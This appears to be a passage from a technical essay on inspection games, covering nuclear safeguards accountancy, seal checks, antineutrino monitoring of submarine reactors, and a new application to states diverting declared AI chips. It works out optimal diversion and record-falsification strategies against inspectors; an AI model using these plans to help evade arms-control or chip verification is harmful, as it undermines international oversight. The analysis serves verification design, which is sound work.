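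As Avenhaus and Krieger report Dresher's convention, an undetected violation costs the inspector 1, a detected one gains the inspector 1, and compliance is worth 0. The game is zero-sum, so the operator's payoffs are the reverse:

| | Operator violates in year 1 | Operator waits |
|---|---|---|
| Visit in year 1 | −1 | 1 |
| No visit in year 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the second column, if the inspector visits in year 1, no visit is left for year 2, so an operator who has waited can safely violate then. If the inspector doesn't visit in year 1, the inspector is sure to come in year 2, and the operator complies.

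Suppose the inspector visits in year 1 with probability p. Violating in year 1 then gives the operator (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average, and waiting gives it p. As with the Munich ticket inspections, these payoffs are equal in equilibrium, so p is 1/3. Similarly, if the operator violates in year 1 with probability q, the inspector loses 1 − 2q on average by visiting and q by holding back, so q is also 1/3. The value of the game to the operator is 1/3.

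Together, these probabilities mean that the operator gets away with a violation in four cases out of nine, gets caught in one, and complies in the other four. Its advantage comes entirely from seeing the visits. If it had to pick a year in advance, a visit in a randomly chosen year would catch it half the time, and it would gain nothing on average.

### More years

Dresher solved longer games by working backward from shorter ones. With three years and one visit, an operator who waits through the first year gets 1 if the visit has taken place. Otherwise it faces the two-year game, which is worth 1/3. Violating at once must be exactly as good as waiting:

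1 − 2p = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1/3

This gives p = 1/4 and a value of 1/2. For n years and m visits, the general result is

value to the operator = C(n − 1, m) / (C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m))

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i years out of n. For five years and one visit, this is 4/(1 + 5) = 2/3. For two visits, it is 6/(1 + 5 + 10) = 3/8.

The next table compares these values with those for an operator who can't see the visits. If the inspector chooses the years at random, that operator gets caught with probability m/n, so its expected gain from a violation is 1 − 2m/n. It complies if this is negative.

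| Visits in five years | Value if the operator sees visits | Value if it doesn't | Chance of a visit in year 1 if it sees visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 31% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0 | 42% |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0 | 48% |

If the operator can see when a visit happens, the inspector should favor a late visit, because an early one leaves the remaining years unprotected. With one visit in five years, the best schedule gives the visit a 1/6 chance of falling in each of the first four years and a 1/3 chance of falling in the last. The operator plans to violate in each of the first four years with probability 1/6, provided the visit has not yet happened, and with probability 1/3 it does not violate before the visit. After the visit, it can violate undetected in any remaining year. The operator gets away with a violation 78% of the time and is caught 11% of the time.

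Heavier penalties don't remove the operator's incentive to violate. If the operator loses b instead of 1 when caught, the two-year game is worth 1/(2 + b) to it. This value shrinks as b grows but never reaches zero, because the operator can always wait for the visit and violate afterward. Avenhaus and Krieger conclude that no change to the operator's payoffs can fully deter it.

This loophole exists because the number of visits is fixed. In *Recursive inspection games*, von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead fix an overall frequency and use a public random draw. If the inspector tossed a coin every year, visits would still average one every two years, but the operator could never be sure a year was safe. With b = 1, the operator would gain nothing from violating, and with any larger b it would lose. But the inspectorate would have to be ready for two visits in some two-year spans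 and would make none in others.

Von Stengel also considers an inspector who publicly commits to the best visit probabilities, an idea that Maschler introduced for Dresher's game in 1966. The operator then complies as long as any visits remain and violates only after the last one, whereas without commitment some operators risk violating earlier. Commitment doesn't change the operator's expected payoff, but the inspector does better because there are no early violations. If a detected violation is half as bad for the inspector as an undetected one, commitment lowers the inspector's expected loss in the two-year game from 2/3 to 1/3.

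### Several removals

Von Stengel's game also covers an operator who needs several removals to collect enough material for a bomb. The operator can make up to k removals, at most one per period, and keeps its gains from earlier ones even if the inspector catches it later. Getting caught ends the game and brings a penalty of b times the reward for the removal in progress.

Let rᵢ be the reward for the i-th successful removal. With b = 1, the denominator is the same as in Dresher's game:

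value to the operator = (r₁ × C(n − 1, m) + … + rₖ × C(n − k, m)) / (C(n, 0) + … + C(n, m))

With five years and one visit again, and a total reward of 1, the value is 0.67 if one removal is enough. It falls to 0.50 if the operator needs three equally valuable removals, and to 0.38 if the first two are worth 0.1 each and the third 0.8. Splitting the removal hurts the operator here, unlike in material accountancy. When a visit is certain to uncover a removal in progress, the operator can't hide it in measurement errors, and each further removal adds another chance of being caught.

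An operator who wants several removals also tends to start sooner. Suppose all rewards are equal and getting caught merely ends the game (b = 0). With five years and one visit, an operator acts in the first year with probability 1/5 if it wants a single removal, and 1/2 if it wants as many as possible.

After a year without a visit, the inspector does not know whether the operator took anything, but the backward calculation assumes that both sides know. Von Stengel's main result is that the inspector does not need this knowledge, because the best visit probabilities depend only on b and on how many periods and visits remain.

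The two-year game shows where this comes from. If the next removal has a reward of r and a penalty of f, acting now gives the operator (1 − p)r − pf and waiting gives it pr. These are equal when

p = 1/(2 + f/r)

Only the ratio of penalty to reward matters, so if that ratio is always b, the inspector should visit with the same probability whichever removal comes next. Von Stengel proves that proportional penalties are also necessary for this, given that getting caught ends the game and that the payoff otherwise depends only on the number of successes. For example, with a fixed penalty of 0.1, the inspector should visit in the first of the two years with probability 33% if the next removal is worth 0.1, but 47% if it is the final one, worth 0.8. An inspector who didn't know which removal came next would not know which probability to use.

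Von Stengel defends the proportional rule by arguing that the operator knows what is at stake even when the inspector doesn't, but the rule still seems a demanding condition. Sanctions that are equally severe at every stage would violate it, and a requirement that the operator return everything it has taken generally would too.

### Playing for time

In Dresher's game, an inspection detects a violation only if both occur in the same period. But many violations leave a lasting trace, such as a broken seal or a missing container, so any later inspection will detect them, and the operator can only hope that detection comes late.

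Diamond solved a game of this kind in 1982. It comes from a reliability engineering problem in which a machine may fail unnoticed and the cost grows until somebody checks it. In the safeguards version that Avenhaus and Krieger present, each year ends with a full inventory that finds every violation. During the year, the inspector makes one surprise visit, which the operator doesn't notice unless it leads to detection. The operator chooses when to start the violation, and its payoff is the time from then until detection.

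Suppose the operator delays the start of its violation by a day. It loses one day of undetected violation, but if the visit falls on that day, the violation will go undetected until the end of the year. In equilibrium these two effects balance on every date when the operator might start. The visit must therefore have probability density 1/(1 − t) when a fraction t of the year has passed. The total probability reaches 1 at t = 1 − 1/e, after about 7.6 months. The inspector never visits later than this, and the operator never starts later. To apply the schedule, the inspector can draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and visit at time 1 − e^(−u).

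The operator starts on the first day with probability 1/e, or 37%. If the operator never started then, the inspector would have no reason to come early. The operator starts during the next 3.8 months with probability 17%, and during the 3.8 months after that with probability 46%. The expected time to detection is 1/e of a year, or 4.4 months.

With more visits, the inspector still makes only one random draw, which sets all the visit dates, each in its own part of the year. The mathematics is much harder, but the violator still starts on the first day with positive probability and never starts after a cut-off date.

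### Visits that the operator can see

On-site inspections are hard to keep secret from the site's operator. In a 2005 game by Avenhaus and Canty, the operator sees each visit and can then decide whether to start a violation. The operator has no reason to start shortly before a visit, so it starts either on the first day or right after a visit.

If the only visit comes at time t, the operator's delay before detection is t if it starts diverting on the first day and 1 − t if it starts right after the visit. The inspector minimizes the longer delay by visiting at mid-year. The operator chooses each option half the time, so that the inspector gains nothing by moving the date. With k visits, the inspector spaces them evenly, and the operator is equally likely to start in any of the k + 1 intervals.

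| Visits per year | Starts on day one, unseen visits | Time to detection, unseen visits | Starts on day one, seen visits | Time to detection, seen visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 4.4 months | 50% | 6 months |
| 2 | 21% | 2.6 months | 33% | 4 months |
| 3 | 15% | 1.8 months | 25% | 3 months |

In both games the operator is at least as likely to start immediately as on any other single date, and it never starts near the end of the year. Later starts cluster right after inspections if the operator can see them, and spread over most of the year if it can't. In Dresher's game with a committed inspector, the operator does nearly the opposite and waits for the last visit.

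Seeing the visits helps the operator more when there are many of them. For large k, the expected time to detection is 1/(k + 1) of a year when the operator can see the visits and close to 1/(2k + 2/3) when it can't, so secrecy nearly halves the time.

Unseen inspections can also deter an operator whom visible ones would not. Suppose the operator gains a fixed amount for each month that a violation goes undetected and, on detection, incurs a penalty equal to five months of these gains. One unseen visit a year deters this operator because the expected delay before detection is only 4.4 months, but one visible visit does not, because the delay is 6 months.

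### Visits that go wrong

Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, add false alarms (with probability α) and misses (with probability β) to Diamond's game with one visit. Their example is a factory that saves money by letting its waste run into a river. A false alarm brings the operator no penalty and helps him, because he learns that the visit is over and starts the violation immediately.

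The latest date on which either side acts, as a fraction of the year, is

T = 1 − (1 − α)^((1 − β)/α)

The expected time to detection, again as a fraction of the year, is equal to the probability of starting on the first day:

V = (α + (1 − α)(1 − β)(1 − T)) / (1 − β + α)

The table follows from these formulas.

| False alarm probability α | Miss probability β | Latest start | Starts on day one | Time to detection |
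|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.6 months | 37% | 4.4 months |
| 5% | 0 | 7.7 months | 37% | 4.5 months |
| 5% | 20% | 6.7 months | 45% | 5.4 months |
| 5% | 50% | 4.8 months | 61% | 7.3 months |

False alarms hardly affect when the operator starts diverting material, but the operator starts earlier if inspectors are more likely to miss the diversion. It delays in the hope that the visit will pass first, and it has less reason to wait if the visit would probably find nothing.

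Missed violations have the same effect when the operator can see the visits. If the inspector visits only once, misses half of all violations and raises no false alarms, the visit should come after four months instead of six. The operator starts violating on the first day with probability 2/3, and detection takes eight months on average.

If false alarms also harm the operator, extra visits may fail to deter a violation, because they reduce the operator's payoff from complying as well as from violating. Avenhaus and Krieger give an example in which each visit has an 80% chance of missing a violation and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, and no number of visits makes compliance the operator's best choice.

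### Should inspection dates be predictable?

Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, studied this question for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They counted 36 possible combinations of assumptions and analyzed four of them in detail. One application was to the halls where German nuclear power plants store spent fuel in sealed casks. Each cask holds 19 fuel elements with about 5 kg of plutonium apiece, so a diverter would need to open only one cask.

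With one extra visit a year, the expected detection time ranges from 4.4 months, for an unseen visit on any date, to 6 months for a visible one. If the visit is unseen but must fall at the end of a quarter, the expected time is 5.5 months. With two visits, it drops to 2.6 months if they are unseen and can take place on any date, and to 4 months in the other three variants. Only the 2.6-month result is shorter than the three months the IAEA assumes it takes to turn the plutonium in spent fuel into weapon parts.

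The study also considers how many seals to check per visit. In a hall with 100 casks, checking 78 randomly chosen seals has a 78% chance of finding a single broken one. If the operator sees the visits, the formula for expected detection time depends only on the total number of seals checked, so one visit with 78 seals and two visits with 39 each both give 6.75 months. A single visit is therefore preferable because it requires less travel and paperwork, but checking a seal takes about five minutes, and a one-day visit leaves only two to three hours for this work, which is too little for 78 seals.

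Avenhaus and Krieger advise inspectorates that can't agree on a model to plan for the worst case, an operator who sees the visits. The best single visit is then at mid-year, and the inspectorate may announce the date, which they concede is surprising in a study of unannounced inspections. An announcement does no harm in their game because the operator gets six months whether he starts on the first day or right after the visit. Random dates that average to mid-year would work equally well, but they are harder to organize and more of a burden for the plant.

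The advice holds only if the operator would see the visits anyway. If it wouldn't, announcing a mid-year visit raises the expected detection time from 4.4 to 6 months. The advice also assumes that violations leave a trace. In Dresher's game, where they don't, an operator who knew the date of a visit would violate in a different year, and the visit would be useless.

Ball and Knoepfle (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, similarly distinguish inspections that reveal past conduct from monitoring that reveals only current conduct. For the second kind, they cite Lazear's (2006) result that the cheapest policy is to spread the checks at random. In their own model, which concerns the first kind, an employer commits to a schedule of costly inspections and fires a worker found to have shirked. The project can end in a breakthrough, which work makes more likely, or in a breakdown,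 which work helps to prevent.

If the main task is to achieve a breakthrough, inspections at regular intervals are the cheapest way to deter shirking. Shirking delays the breakthrough, so the project will probably still be running on the inspection date. If the main task is to avoid a breakdown, the employer should inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment. A shirker expects the project to collapse soon, so a random inspection that could come tomorrow is a stronger deterrent than a fixed date far in the future. Without breakthroughs or breakdowns, regular inspections are generally best. By the same logic, regular visits would work better against slow skimming with no natural end, and random visits would work better against a diverter who expects to finish soon and no longer care about inspections.

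Those results for the two kinds of task assume perfect inspections. When shirking doesn't always leave evidence, a second inspection soon after the first is mostly wasted, because it will rarely produce a different result. Ball and Knoepfle find that a mixed schedule is then best for work that prevents breakdowns. Each inspection is followed by a fixed period with no inspections, and the next one takes place at the end of that period with some positive probability. If it doesn't, it arrives at random after that, at a constant rate. If inspections are very unreliable, a regular schedule is best even for this kind of work.

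## Can the diverter falsify records instead of leaving a gap?

In the accountancy games so far, the operator takes material and leaves the records alone, so the loss shows up as a gap between the books and the physical count. An operator can also report false figures that make the balance close. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic (1975), in *Material Accountability and Its Verification*, describe both methods and note that an operator can combine them.

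The second route, falsifying records, exists because the IAEA relies on the operator's data. The operator measures everything and reports the results. Inspectors remeasure a random sample, and if their figures agree with the operator's, the IAEA uses the operator's data to close the balance. The IAEA therefore runs two tests, one on the discrepancies between the two sets of measurements and one on the inventory difference.

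### The theorem with two balances

Suppose first that the inspector remeasures everything and closes a separate balance. The operator removes M, leaves M₁ of it as a gap and hides the rest, M₂, with false entries. The reported inventory difference x then has mean M₁. The inspector's own difference y has mean M, because all of the removed material is still missing. The discrepancy D = y − x has mean M₂.

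The means of x and D add up to M, just like the removals in two balance periods, so the central theorem applies. Let σ_O and σ_I be the standard deviations of the operator's and the inspector's balances, with independent errors. The covariance matrix is:

| | x | D | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | σ_O² | −σ_O² | 0 |
| D | −σ_O² | σ_O² + σ_I² | σ_I² |

The operator's best plan follows the row sums, which gives M₁ = 0 and M₂ = M. It leaves no gap and falsifies everything. The inspector's best test is on the sum x + D, which is y, the inspector's own balance:

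1 − β = Φ(M/σ_I − U(1 − α))

In *Verification of Nuclear Material Balances* (1980), Avenhaus, Beedgen and Neu derive the same result from the Neyman-Pearson lemma. They define D with the opposite sign, so the inspector's balance appears in this literature as "MUF − D". They also warn that the inventory difference still matters. If the inspector tested only D, the operator would leave the whole loss as a gap, and the detection probability would equal the false alarm probability.

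Avenhaus and Canty (1996), in *Accountancy Verification*, ask whether the inspector should use the operator's suspect data when making a decision. The data add nothing against the diverter's best plan. In the four-period plant, an inspector whose measurements are as precise as the operator's detects a removal of 6 kg with probability 79%, compared with 97% if the inspector could trust the reports and average the two balances.

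### Why inspectorates keep two tests

Avenhaus and Nakicenovic explain that an inspectorate wants to see which of the two tests caused an alarm, because this immediately suggests where the error or loss arose. The next table shows what the inspectorate loses by using separate tests in the four-period plant with equally precise measurements. The separate tests on x and D each have a false alarm probability of 2.5%.

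| Gap left in the books | Hidden by false entries | Test on the inspector's balance | Separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 kg | 0 kg | 79% | 71% |
| 4 kg | 2 kg | 79% | 45% |
| 2 kg | 4 kg | 79% | 34% |
| 0 kg | 6 kg | 79% | 43% |

Against separate tests the operator does best with a mixture, since neither part is then large enough to stand out.

The comparison is less one-sided if the inspector measures less precisely than the operator. In one example, Avenhaus and colleagues assume a loss of 5 kg and standard deviations of 2.9 kg for the operator's balance and 6.7 kg for the inspector's. A test on the inspector's balance at α = 5% detects the loss only 19% of the time. The ordinary test on the reported inventory difference would detect a 5 kg gap 53% of the time, but an operator who can falsify records has no reason to leave a gap.

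A likelihood ratio test lies between the two. It measures how much better the data fit some combination of loss and falsification than no loss and no falsification. Goldman and Beedgen (1982), in *The Use of (D,MUF) and Maximum-Likelihood Methods for Detecting Falsification and Diversion*, calculated its power when both balances have a standard deviation of 1 kg. If 2 kg is missing, the test detects the loss with probability 78% when the operator falsifies nothing, 61% when the operator hides half the loss, and 53% when the operator hides all of it, which is the best plan for a diverter. The inspector's balance alone gives 64% in all three cases, so the likelihood ratio test is better only in the first.

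### How much the two conditions matter

The errors may be correlated, for example if both sides calibrate their instruments with the same standard. Let c be the covariance between x and y. The row sums become c and σ_I² − c, and the operator's best plan is to leave a gap of M × c/σ_I², which is half the loss if half of the inspector's error variance comes from the shared standard. The gap helps the operator because a shared error that raises the inspector's balance also raises the reported one, so a high inspector's balance next to a perfectly closed report would look suspicious. The best test and its detection probability stay the same, because x + D is still y.

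The other condition, that the inspector remeasures everything, matters far more. If the inspector copies a figure from the operator, any falsification in that figure enters y. For example, if the inspector weighs the stock but copies the shipment figures, the operator can hide the loss in those figures, and the chance of an alarm is no higher than for an honest operator.

Most inspectors measure a sample, so any entry might be checked, but an operator can hope that the false ones won't be. Suppose a store holds 100 containers. The inspector remeasures 20 at random and multiplies their total discrepancy by five to estimate the discrepancy for the whole store. Measurement errors give this estimate a standard deviation of 2 kg, so the alarm threshold at α = 5% is 3.3 kg.

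If the operator hides 6 kg by changing every record by 60 g, the inspector's estimate has a mean of 6 kg and the detection probability is 91%. If the operator instead changes one container's record by 6 kg, the inspector has a 20% chance of picking that container, and doing so raises the estimate to about 30 kg. Otherwise only measurement error can cause an alarm, so the overall detection probability is 24%. For a loss of 1 kg, the single falsification is more likely to be detected, at 20% compared with 13% for the spread falsification.

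Avenhaus, Beedgen and Goeres (1983), in *Sampling for the Verification of Materials Balances*, find that this pattern holds generally. An operator who wants to divert a little material spreads the falsification over all entries, where measurement errors may cover it, and one who wants to divert a lot puts it into a few. In their model, the operator switches to falsifying a few entries where the detection probability passes 50%, because they treat D as normally distributed. Sampling widens the spread of D, which makes an alarm less likely when the mean of D is above the alarm threshold and more likely when it is below. In the store, where the inspector finds either the whole falsification or none of it, the operator switches much earlier, at just under 2 kg and a detection probability of 24%.

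*Notes on the MUF-D statistic* (1987), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns about this error in planning inspections. Detection probabilities can be "far too optimistic" if they assume a normal distribution with the spread for honest data. For the store, this calculation gives a 91% chance of detecting the single false record, when the correct figure is 24%. Even with the correct, larger spread, the normal formula gives 59%.

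Reliable sampling takes a lot of work. For a fuel plant at Hanau in West Germany, with about 1,300 kg of uranium-235 in its opening inventory, the 1980 study calculated that a 95% chance of picking at least one false entry requires 130 hours of measurement if the operator hides 1 kg, 32 hours for 5 kg and 16 hours for 12.5 kg. These figures ignore measurement errors, so the true detection probability is lower for small losses. The 1983 study includes the errors and shows that the operator then makes larger changes to the records of the materials measured least precisely, and the inspector takes larger samples of them.

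### Making the accounts less precise

The alarm threshold is proportional to σ, so an operator who can increase σ before the inspector fixes the test gets a higher threshold at the same α. The operator may be able to do this without adding real noise. Avenhaus and colleagues point out in the 1980 study that an operator may deliberately overstate its systematic error, and that an inspector would find this hard to refute. They see an advantage in the inspector's own balance because the operator's systematic error doesn't enter it.

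The table shows both moves for an inspector who relies on the operator's accounts in the four-period plant. The diverter leaves a 6 kg loss as a gap, and α is 5%. In the last column, the threshold stays at 4.03 kg, the value for a standard deviation of 2.45 kg.

| Standard deviation | Real noise, threshold follows | Overstated, threshold follows | Real noise, fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.45 kg | 79% | 79% | 79% |
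| 3.5 kg | 53% | 54% | 71% |
| 5 kg | 33% | 18% | 65% |

A large overstatement helps the operator more than real noise of the same size, because real noise sometimes pushes the balance over the threshold by itself.

### Masking a submarine reactor

*Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (Cogswell and Huber, 2021) analyzes a case in which the inspected state has a legitimate reason to add uncertainty. Submarine reactors can contain weapons-grade uranium, and an inspector wants to confirm that the reactor is still on board. The reactor's fission products emit antineutrinos even after shutdown, and a detector under the berth can count them without anyone entering the vessel.

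The count would also reveal how much power the submarine used on patrol, which navies keep secret. Cogswell and Huber therefore let the state vary the distance between detector and reactor within an agreed range, without telling the inspector the distance. Moving the detector from 5 m to 7.1 m halves the signal, which they call a masking factor of 2.

If the inspector only counts events, uncertainty about the reactor's distance makes a missing reactor harder to detect. At Cogswell and Huber's event rates, a 100 kg detector should register about 13 events in two months from a fresh reactor core at 5 m, 8 at 7.1 m, and 2.5 if there is no reactor. If the inspector knows that the distance is 5 m, it can report a missing reactor at seven events or fewer, which keeps false alarms below 5% and detects a missing reactor 99.6% of the time. If the distance may be 7.1 m, the inspector has to lower the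 threshold to three events to stay below 5%, and the detection probability drops to 76%. Cogswell and Huber also use the energies of the events, and find that a detector of around 100 kg is enough for a detection probability of 90% when a submarine berths alone.

Two submarines side by side are much harder to check, because the reactor of one can be mistaken for the missing reactor of the other. Each has its own detector, and the state chooses a near or far position for both. The inspector doesn't know the choice and has to assume the worst distances when setting the threshold and calculating the detection probability. In one example, the detection probability is close to 100% if the inspector's assumptions match the real distances, and 4% in the worst case. For a masking factor of 2, the detectors have to be more than ten times as heavy as without masking.

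### What the inspector can do

Cogswell and Huber suggest keeping the masking factor below 1.5 for submarines that berth together, which limits the uncertainty that the state may add. Alternatively, each submarine could spend a few days alone at a separate site, which would give the inspector better measurements. A one-ton detector there would need six days for a fresh core.

In material accountancy, the inspector can agree on a precision standard with the operator in advance and calculate the threshold from it, whatever the plant's actual σ. Real noise then still lowers the detection probability, but far less, as the last column of the previous table shows, and overstating the error no longer helps a diverter. However, an honest operator with noisy accounts faces a higher false alarm probability, 21% instead of 5% at a standard deviation of 5 kg. That gives operators a reason to measure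 well, though it is hard on the operator of an old plant that can't meet the standard. The accuracies that the IAEA expects of each type of plant could serve as a starting point for the standard.

An agreement can also cap the uncertainty. For a 90% chance of detecting 6 kg at α = 5%, σ must not exceed 2.05 kg. The inspector could treat any balance with a larger σ as inconclusive and require a new count, even if the inventory difference is zero.

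### When false entries are safest

With several balance periods and independent errors, the theorem again gives a row sum of zero for every reported inventory difference, so the operator leaves no gap in any period. It divides the removals according to the covariance matrix of the inspector's measurements, and its own instruments no longer affect the timing. If the inspector's errors have the same pattern as the operator's in the four-period plant, the plan is still to remove 2, 1, 1 and 2 kg.

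The operator then has reason to place false entries in periods with many genuine corrections, if those corrections make the inspector's figures less certain. For example, suppose the inspector checks shipments against the receivers' records and the third year has many honest corrections. These have the same effect as a less precise flow measurement, so the operator's best plan is to remove a larger share of the material that year, and the detection probability falls. Corrections don't help the operator in this way if they only move a shipment from one year to the next, or if the inspector measures the flows independently.

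False entries must also stay consistent over time. An overstated closing stock becomes the next year's opening stock, so the operator must repeat the overstatement at each later count or let the loss appear. For this reason, false entries totalling 5 kg in the Hanau study cover a removal of only 2.5 kg. Avenhaus and Leitner (1983) include such constraints in *Verification of the Near Real Time Accountancy Data*, which derives the best test for a sequence of periods. Beedgen (1985) cautions in *Data Verification and Materials Accountancy for Two Accounting Periods* that even the two-period case may differ fundamentally from the one-period case.

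An operator who plans to use deliberate noise, by contrast, has to introduce it before the inspector fixes the threshold, and so would keep imprecise accounts first and remove material later.

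## What do the models predict for a state removing chips year by year?

A state that has declared its AI chips under an international agreement could divert some of them, much as a plant operator could divert plutonium. No published inspection game seems to cover this case. Proposals such as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommend random audits of a chip register but don't analyze how a state would respond to them. Predictions therefore have to come from applying the nuclear theorems to chips. The four-year example used here is invented, and its results are new calculations, not published findings.

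### The chip balance

The yearly balance for chips has the same form as the one for plutonium:

inventory difference = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements − closing count

A state that starts the year with 400,000 chips, makes or imports 410,000, exports 6,000 and retires 3,000 should have 801,000 at the end. If inspectors count 800,000, the inventory difference is 1,000 chips.

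Several proposals would give inspectors these figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that limits the scale of AI training. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, would have to be in a declared facility. Each state would submit a register of these chips within 120 days, listing their locations, types and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. It would also announce every transfer two weeks in advance.

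For production, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes a global registry whose entries inspectors would check against factory logs, customs papers and purchase data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates inspections of chip factories, including inventory audits, as highly feasible within a year. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, seven of which include a register of chip locations.

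Current US export controls provide much less. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that the government's records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, not how many a site holds now. Only data centers in a special licensing program have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, so nobody could close a balance for most exported chips today.

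Every chip has its own serial number, so there is no weighing error and a careful count can be exact. The uncertainty comes from the flows: retirements that nobody witnessed, transfers that only one side recorded, and clerical mistakes.

### How many chips break?

A state can report any number of broken chips, so an inspector needs an independent estimate of how many to expect. Published failure rates are a poor guide because they measure different things. Avellar and Grunewald report that technicians at one US supercomputing center physically replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 chips per year. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a cluster of 128 older Nvidia chips in which one chip (0.8%) needed replacement within a year.

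Some published failure rates are much higher, but they count interruptions. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* extrapolates an annual failure rate of about 9% from Meta's training of a large model on 16,384 H100s, where faults in the chips or their memory caused 220 disruptions in 54 days. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failures at IBM of 2–5% per month, many of which the vendor had to repair. But a fault seldom destroys a chip. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of errors on a university system, where the usual remedy was to reset the chip or reboot the machine. Serious memory errors affected six of 848 chips, mostly during initial testing.

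Owners may also keep working chips for a long time. According to a blog post by Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud division said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

With a stock of 800,000 chips, a retirement rate of 0.45% means 3,600 chips a year, and a rate of 9% means 72,000. A state that loses 3,600 could report 13,600 and keep the other 10,000. Its reported rate would be 1.7%, well within the published range.

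Chance accounts for little of this uncertainty. If each chip breaks independently with a probability of 0.45%, the yearly total varies by only about 60 chips around 3,600, so an inspector who knew the true rate would notice a few hundred extra retirements. But the inspector doesn't know the rate, and an inspector who misjudges it one year will probably misjudge it in the same direction the next.

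### A four-year example

Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips in the first year and doubles its stock every year, to 800,000 in the fourth. It wants to divert 10,000 in total. The inspector closes a balance each year, using an independent estimate of retirements where they can't trust the state's figure. They allow a false alarm probability of 5% over all four years. The error in each balance has a standard deviation of 0.5% of that year's stock. With an error of 0.5 percentage points in the retirement rate, for example, the inspector couldn't tell whether the state's chips fail at 0.45% a year or at about twice that rate.

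In the simplest version, the errors come from the flows and not from the counts, so neighboring balances share no error, the errors in different years are independent, and all covariances are zero. By the central theorem, the state should then divide its removals in proportion to the yearly variances. The last column adds an equally large error that is the same percentage of the stock in all four years, as happens when the inspector misjudges the failure rate.

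| Year | Declared stock | Standard deviation | Best plan, independent errors | Best plan, common error added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 500 | 118 | 516 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 1,000 | 471 | 1,097 |
| 3 | 400,000 | 2,000 | 1,882 | 2,452 |
| 4 | 800,000 | 4,000 | 7,529 | 5,935 |
| Detection probability | | | 70% | 31% |

With independent errors, the standard deviation doubles each year, so the variance and the state's best removal both quadruple. The state removes three quarters of the chips in the last year. The sum of the four differences has a standard deviation of 4,610 chips, and the inspector raises an alarm if the sum exceeds about 7,580.

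The common error adds more uncertainty because its yearly parts can't cancel. They add up to 500 + 1,000 + 2,000 + 4,000 = 7,500 chips. Together with the independent errors, this gives the sum a standard deviation of 8,803 chips. The alarm threshold rises to about 14,500, well above the number the state wants to take.

The common error also moves some of the removals to earlier years. If it were the only error, the state would do best to take the same fraction of its stock every year, 0.67%, because the loss would then look exactly like a slightly higher failure rate. Any other pattern would reveal the diversion, because no single failure rate could explain it.

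### Why the removals come late

Whether the models predict that a state will wait depends on how the inspector uses the yearly figures. The next table compares several plans, assuming independent errors and a 5% false alarm probability divided equally among the separate tests.

| Removal in years 1 to 4 | Test on the sum | Separate yearly tests | Best test against this plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118, 471, 1,882, 7,529 | 70% | 46% | 70% |
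| 0, 0, 0, 10,000 | 70% | 62% | 80% |
| 667, 1,333, 2,667, 5,333 | 70% | 56% | 85% |
| 2,500 each year | 70% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000, 0, 0, 0 | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Taking all 10,000 chips in year 1 would shift that year's balance by 20 standard deviations. An equal split is also very risky here, because taking 2,500 chips in year 1 would still shift the balance by five standard deviations. The same split would be close to the best plan in a plant with steady operations. When the stock is growing, a state that removes chips every year has to take very few at the start.

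If the inspector tested only the sum, though, a removal in year 1 would be no riskier than any other, and a state that wanted its chips early would take them. To make early removal riskier, the inspector could also test each of the first three yearly balances with a false alarm probability of 0.1%, leaving 4.7% for the test on the sum. The guaranteed detection probability would drop only from 70% to 69%, while a removal of all 10,000 chips would be practically certain to cause an alarm in year 1 or 2 and would have at least a 97% chance of causing one in year 3.

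A growing stock helps a state that can wait. If the stock doubles once more, to 1.6 million, and the inspector still allows 5% false alarms over the whole period, the state's best plan is to take about 7,500 of the 10,000 chips in year 5. The detection probability falls from 70% to 29%. An error of 0.5% is 500 chips in year 1 but 8,000 in year 5. To keep the same protection against a fixed number of missing chips, inspectors have to keep the error constant in chips, which means halving the percentage each time the stock doubles.

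### The value of having chips early

The theorem assumes that the state doesn't care when it gets the material. Plutonium stays usable in storage, but a chip is useful only while it works and its performance is still competitive. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, measured the time from each chip design's release to the last model trained on it that was among the ten largest of its time. For five designs since 2017, the median was 3.9 years.

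Counting chip-years (one chip used for one year) is one way to compare plans. If chips leave at the start of each year, the best plan for independent errors gives the state about 13,200 chip-years by the end of year 4. Taking everything in year 1 gives 40,000.

However, a chip taken later also performs better. According to *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, performance per dollar doubles roughly every two years. If performance per chip grows as fast, a new chip in year 4 does 2.8 times as much work per year as a new chip did in year 1. A state may therefore be content to wait if it is building capacity for the future, but not if it wants results within the four years.

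The theorem can be extended to a state in a hurry. Suppose it needs both 10,000 chips and at least 20,000 chip-years by the end of year 4. Let tᵢ be the years of use left for a chip taken in year i, so the values are 4, 3, 2 and 1. With independent errors, the same minimization as in the proof, with one more condition, gives

removal in year i = varianceᵢ × (λ + μ × tᵢ)

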